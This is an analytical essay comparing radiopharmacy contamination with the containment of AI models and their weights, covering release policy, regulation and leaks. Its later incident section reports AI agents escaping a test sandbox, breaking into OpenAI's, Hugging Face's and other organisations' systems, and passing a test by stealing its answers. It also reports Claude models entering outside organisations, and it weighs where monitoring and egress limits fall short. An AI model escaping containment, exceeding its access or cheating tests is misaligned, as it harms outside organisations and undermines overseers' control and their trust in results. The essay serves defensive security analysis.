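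Staged access lets a developer watch real use before releasing a model widely. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to a small group that included large technology companies and banks, and in June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). If 150 organisations each gave a model 1,000 tasks and reported no serious failure, the failure rate would be below about one in 50,000 by the rule of three. A public service handling 100 million similar tasks a day could still have 2,000 serious failures daily.

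That estimate also covers only honest use. Trusted partners are unlikely to attack the model, so a trial among banks that passes without incident is weak evidence of what criminals could do with it. The developer needs testers who try to attack the model during the trial, or the first serious attacks will come when it opens the service to everyone.

When a developer transfers model weights to a cloud partner, containment also depends on the partner's building, staff and administrators, which the developer's own penetration test does not cover. A sensible release rule would require one person to confirm that both sites have passed before the key is transferred, much as a manufacturer's approval of a medicine also depends on its suppliers' materials.

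Open-weight release needs the strictest tests because it cannot be undone if a later test finds a problem. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals, so testers should try this themselves and measure what the altered model can do, as well as testing the model as supplied.

A developer can bring researchers to the weights before publication, as Volkov and colleagues proposed for auditors, and get much of the scrutiny that publication would provide. Supporters of open weights are right that publication allows more testers, since it gives every researcher the deepest form of access, and thousands of outsiders may find flaws the developer missed.

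### Who can stop a release in late 2026?

For now, the developer usually decides whether to authorise a release. Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a company holding itself back. Its decision to put off pretraining for security and alignment did not follow any incident, according to the company statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson.

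This delays training, not a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

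Anthropic's wait happens to last 14 days, as long as a media fill's incubation, but incubation itself helps reveal contamination because microbes in the broth have time to multiply until someone can see them. A fault in a model does not grow while the model sits idle, so Anthropic will benefit only from the tests its staff run in that time. The wait also governs what the company does with the model, and does not by itself stop a thief.

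Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Anthropic set the standard and will also judge whether it has met it. A Qualified Person usually works for the manufacturer too, but the law defines the job and outside inspectors check the work.

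The White House has agreed a role for outsiders, although a weak one. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

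The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of these commitments lets them block a release. The commitments also don't mention weights by name. "Technical safety controls" could include an enclave or an egress limit, but a company could also meet the deadlines with misuse controls alone.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

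The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This category is presumed to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Act's introductory text mentions model theft, accidental leaks and securing the weights. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless their model has systemic risk.

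| Who can act | What they can do | Is it binding? | Does it cover the security of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's management | Delay its own training and releases | Only while it chooses | Yes, as a main reason for the training delay |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Inspect the company | No | Not by name |
| European Commission | Evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider | Yes, in the EU | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

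Even the Commission does not approve models before release the way a Qualified Person approves a batch. It acts under a law about models on the EU market, so its authority is less certain over a model that a developer keeps for internal use, although a thief may want that model most. "Adequate" cybersecurity has no agreed measure comparable to a cloudy container. If an inspector told a company that its protection was inadequate, the company could reply with a clean record of penetration tests, and they would then have to argue about how good the testers were.

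## How has each kind of containment failed in practice?

An accident shows definitively that something got through, whereas people can dispute the quality of a penetration test. Investigators have described two radiopharmacy failures in detail, one in which a virus reached patients and one in which radiation injured a worker. The AI cases are more recent, and much of what is known about them comes from the companies involved.

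### One vial in Maryland

On 14 October 2004, a pharmacist in Timonium, Maryland, attached a radioactive isotope to a patient's white blood cells for a scan. The patient had hepatitis C and HIV. About 12 hours later, the same pharmacy prepared a vial of technetium-99m sestamibi, which doctors use to image blood flow in the heart. Sixteen patients at three clinics received doses from the vial and caught hepatitis C. One of them died, according to Relias Media's *HCV outbreak linked to nuclear cardiac imaging*.

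Investigators also tested 59 people who had received doses from six other vials, and none had a new infection. The virus in the infected patients was 97.8 to 98.5 per cent similar to the virus in the blood the pharmacy had handled. Nobody appeared to have caught HIV.

The pharmacy had a separate room for blood work, but that room had no dose calibrator, so the pharmacist carried the isotope, and later the syringe of labelled cells, into the main room to measure them. Pharmacists on blood duty also went to the main room to answer the telephone. Staff kept unwrapped syringes in the clean-air cabinets for convenience, so a used syringe could be mistaken for a new one.

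Two further layers could not make up for this. Staff heated the sestamibi, which would have killed the virus, but they diluted it again afterwards and could have contaminated it then. A media fill would not have detected the virus either, because viruses do not grow in nutrient broth. Investigators suspected that staff had reused needles and syringes during dilution, but never established exactly how the blood got in.

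The outbreak came to light partly by luck. On 12 November, a county health office learned of a hepatitis C case and interviewed the patient, who mentioned knowing someone with the same diagnosis at another hospital. The two had met on 15 October while having heart scans at a clinic, and a third case then turned up in the clinic's records, according to Diagnostic Imaging. By 12 November, four weeks, or 112 half-lives of technetium, had passed since the scans, so the radioactivity was long gone while the virus remained.

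The pharmacy stopped operating during the investigation, according to the Associated Press' *State, CDC probe hepatitis C cluster* (2004). The findings led to proposed changes in the American standard for sterile medicines to keep blood away from other products. The investigators also wanted blood work to have its own equipment, supplies and waste bins, and staff to stay in one area for a whole shift.

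Such mistakes can also happen after a dose leaves the pharmacy. In North Carolina, a technologist injected patients and then used the same needle and syringe to draw saline from a shared vial. Five patients caught hepatitis C. The investigation began only in May 2008, after one of the patients donated blood and tested positive, according to the New England Journal of Medicine.

### A dropped vial in Australia

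On 22 August 2017, an analyst at the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO) was checking the quality of a molybdenum-99 solution. The analyst dropped a vial while removing its metal seal inside a ventilated cabinet, and some of the liquid landed on the analyst's gloves.

The analyst was wearing two pairs of gloves. A radiation monitor showed contamination on both pairs, and then on the skin of both hands. Washing continued all day, but most of the dose had already come from the gloves in the short time before the analyst removed them. Molybdenum emits beta radiation, which passes easily through a thin glove. Gloves that would have stopped a microbe therefore held the radioactive material against the fingers.

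The monitor detected the spill within minutes, but working out the dose took months. ANSTO first estimated 0.85 sieverts, above the annual skin limit of 0.5. Reddening and blisters appeared after 15 days. By December, a medical report suggested that the dose had exceeded 20 sieverts, more than 40 times the limit. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, confirmed that a dose of about that size was plausible but could not calculate it precisely, because ANSTO had thrown away the gloves and cleaned the room.

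ARPANSA found that ANSTO had broken the law. Managers had accepted a high-risk task without recording any measures to reduce the danger, and staff had under-reported similar near misses. Nobody had independently assessed whether trainees could do the work. The sample was also more radioactive than the test required.

ANSTO changed the procedure. It also planned to use weaker samples and to consider automating the work. More problems followed within a year: ARPANSA listed a test sample that was too radioactive in March 2018, an unapproved change affecting safety in May and another molybdenum spill in June. ARPANSA then ordered an independent review of the building, which dated from 1959, according to NEI Magazine.

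Exposures continued at ANSTO's new production plant. In June 2019, two workers there received two to three times the annual limit, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ANSTO workers exposed to radiation*. Production stopped, and ANSTO needed the regulator's approval to restart it (ARPANSA, *Contamination event at ANSTO Nuclear Medicine facility*, 2019).

### Weights that left with permission

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files online for anyone to download.

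Meta's model weights leaked without a break-in because the company was sending out copies itself. Suppose it had sent the file to 1,000 people and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it private. The chance that all of them would is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. Stricter vetting would raise that chance, but it would still fall with each additional copy. The Mistral leak reportedly also came from a copy the developer had chosen to share.

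The LLaMA leak was easy to detect because whoever leaked the files wanted others to have them, whereas a spy would have kept quiet. Meta tried to have copies taken down, but people had already downloaded them. It also responded by giving up containment for the next version, Llama 2, whose weights it published for general download that July.

### An engineer's personal account

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took technical information rather than model weights. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning,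 Ding downloaded the material to a home computer.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, but not the trade-secret ones, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

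On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

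Vetting at hiring would probably not have prevented the theft. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. Regular rescreening, as in the SL5 draft, would have had a better chance, because by early 2023 he was running a company in China while still working for Google.

A limit on outgoing data would have done little. At three kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to six megabytes, which would take 67 minutes to send under a cap of 1,500 bytes per second, though diagrams would take longer. Ding began copying almost two years before his indictment in March 2024.

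### Anthropic's suppliers

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They exploited flaws in software Anthropic had bought for sales, personnel and other administrative work. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

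Cathedral was working under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws, so this was a test as well as an intrusion. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into its own software. It also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

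Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the breach was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post* and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

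Anthropic had other lapses earlier in the year. In March, it accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. An outside expert blamed a shortcut past the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this, according to Fortune (2026). In April, members of an online group reportedly used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through the access of someone at a contractor, according to VKTR. There was no report that they had the model's weights.

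### When the contents act

Radioactive vapour drifts with the air and bacteria multiply where they land, but an AI agent may actively look for a way out of containment if getting out helps it complete its task. It can write programs and send commands to other computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models escaped and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they were trying to solve the test, which they did by stealing the answers. Semafor reports that the models broke into at least five companies.

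Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). There had been earlier signs in May, when OpenAI's agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, when they caused an outage in an internal system.

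This was a failure to contain a model's actions, and nobody stole its weights. A barrier can protect the weights perfectly and still let the model cause harm. An egress limit would hardly help, because commands are small. A ten-kilobyte attack program would pass through a cap of 1,500 bytes per second in under seven seconds.

Repetition makes the problem worse. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was using, has 898 problems. Suppose a developer runs each one 100 times, and each run has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of ending in an escape. The chance of at least one escape is

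$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{89{,}800} \approx 59\%$$

Even this assumes that the runs are independent. If agents can communicate, one that finds a gap can tell the others about it, whereas a gamma ray that gets through a lead wall does not make it easier for the next one to get through.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards would also have spoiled the measurement, so OpenAI had a reason to test its most dangerous model with less protection than usual. A pharmacist sometimes faces a similar choice when shielding gets in the way of sterile technique, but a radioactive source, unlike a model, does not exploit weaker protection. OpenAI now plans tighter network controls, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and regular automated tests of its research systems.

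Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, none of which had noticed, according to The Deep View. A misunderstanding had left the test environment open, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. Anthropic ran these tests with Irregular, an outside evaluation company, so the mistake also involved a handover between two organisations.

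Semafor concludes that confinement is irrelevant because most commercial AI is connected to the internet anyway. That is a fair point about products already on sale, but it is weaker for an unreleased model with its safeguards off, because the developer can still choose where that model runs and which machines it can reach.

### People, shared tools and slow detection

| Case | People and transfers | Shared equipment or suppliers | How it came to light |
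|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 2004 | Pharmacists moved between two rooms | One dose calibrator, loose syringes | A patient's remark, after four weeks |
| Australia, 2017 | An analyst opened vials by hand | No clear role | A monitor, within minutes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta sent copies to researchers | Recipients' own computers | Public posting, after about a week |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee copied files | A personal cloud account | Indictment, almost two years after the first copying |
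| Anthropic, 2026 | No clear role | Suppliers' business software | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's report |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No person carried anything out | Agents could communicate with one another | Hugging Face's disclosure, before OpenAI named its models |

Most of these failures happened during ordinary work, such as measuring a syringe, opening a vial, sharing a model with researchers or buying software for the sales team. The people involved usually had permission to be where they were. Ding clearly differed in motive, but also used an employee's normal access.

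The Maryland case and the Anthropic intrusion are the most similar in structure. The pharmacy kept blood in a separate room but shared a calibrator between that room and the main one. Anthropic protected its own software well enough to hold off Cathedral for days, but connected it to products from companies whose security it did not control. In both cases, a tool that seemed incidental to the dangerous work provided a possible way around the barrier.

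Detection was slow for different reasons. Hepatitis C takes time to produce symptoms, and doctors at different hospitals saw the patients separately. At ANSTO, the alarm worked but staff misjudged what it meant. If someone copies a file of model weights, there may be no noticeable effect.

### Why nobody can compare the failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities, and neither exists for model weights. Australia keeps a national register of radiation incidents, which received almost 400 reports for 2016, most involving low doses. That count is incomplete, because some near misses at ANSTO went unreported. AI developers have no comparable public register of attempted thefts.

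The cases that become public are also unusual because something visible exposed them. Patients fell ill in Maryland, an analyst's hands blistered in Australia, and whoever leaked LLaMA published it. A competent state that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to hide the theft, and a developer that discovered it might keep quiet too. One security expert told Fortune (2026) that if an online group could reach Mythos, China must already have done so. That is a guess about China's capabilities, and there is no public evidence that it happened.

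None of the AI incidents described here was a break-in that captured a frontier model's weights. The defences may be working, or successful thefts may have gone unnoticed. A count of known cases can't show which is true. It also can't show that radiopharmacies are less safe, because their failures are better documented.

### Which layers deserve the most attention?

With so few cases, any ranking is tentative, but none of these failures happened because a barrier was too weak. More lead around the Maryland vial would not have kept the virus out, and stronger encryption during delivery would not have prevented the LLaMA leak once approved researchers could open the files. An egress limit would not have stopped any of the AI incidents either, but this is little evidence against egress limits, because nobody in these cases was trying to move a huge file out through a guarded network.

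Keeping people from holding copies looks more valuable. If researchers had used LLaMA only through an interface, they could not have posted its weights, though they could still have collected its answers for distillation. Withholding copies also depends less on judging character, which helps when an employee may turn dishonest years after being hired. It does not protect know-how that staff need to read.

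Separation comes next, provided that someone checks what the two sides share. For a weight enclave, the equivalent of Maryland's calibrator might be an administrator's account, a backup service or a supplier's update tool. Anthropic's weights apparently stayed out of reach when Cathedral got into its business systems, which is mildly encouraging. But it is unclear whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights from there, so the intrusion was not a proper test of that boundary.

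For models that can act, the most important layer is probably physical disconnection from outside networks and monitoring that the model cannot alter. Developers also have to respond to small oddities. ANSTO had near misses before its accident, and OpenAI had two months of warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face. A rule that paused testing after unexplained behaviour would have delayed OpenAI's testing in May.

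Good records help when other safeguards have failed. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could find three break-ins that the victims had missed, whereas ARPANSA had to reconstruct a radiation dose without the gloves. Logs of access to weights should therefore be stored on a separate system that the staff and models being logged cannot reach. Developers should also keep these logs for years, since deleting them after 12 months would have erased the record of Ding's first uploads before the indictment.
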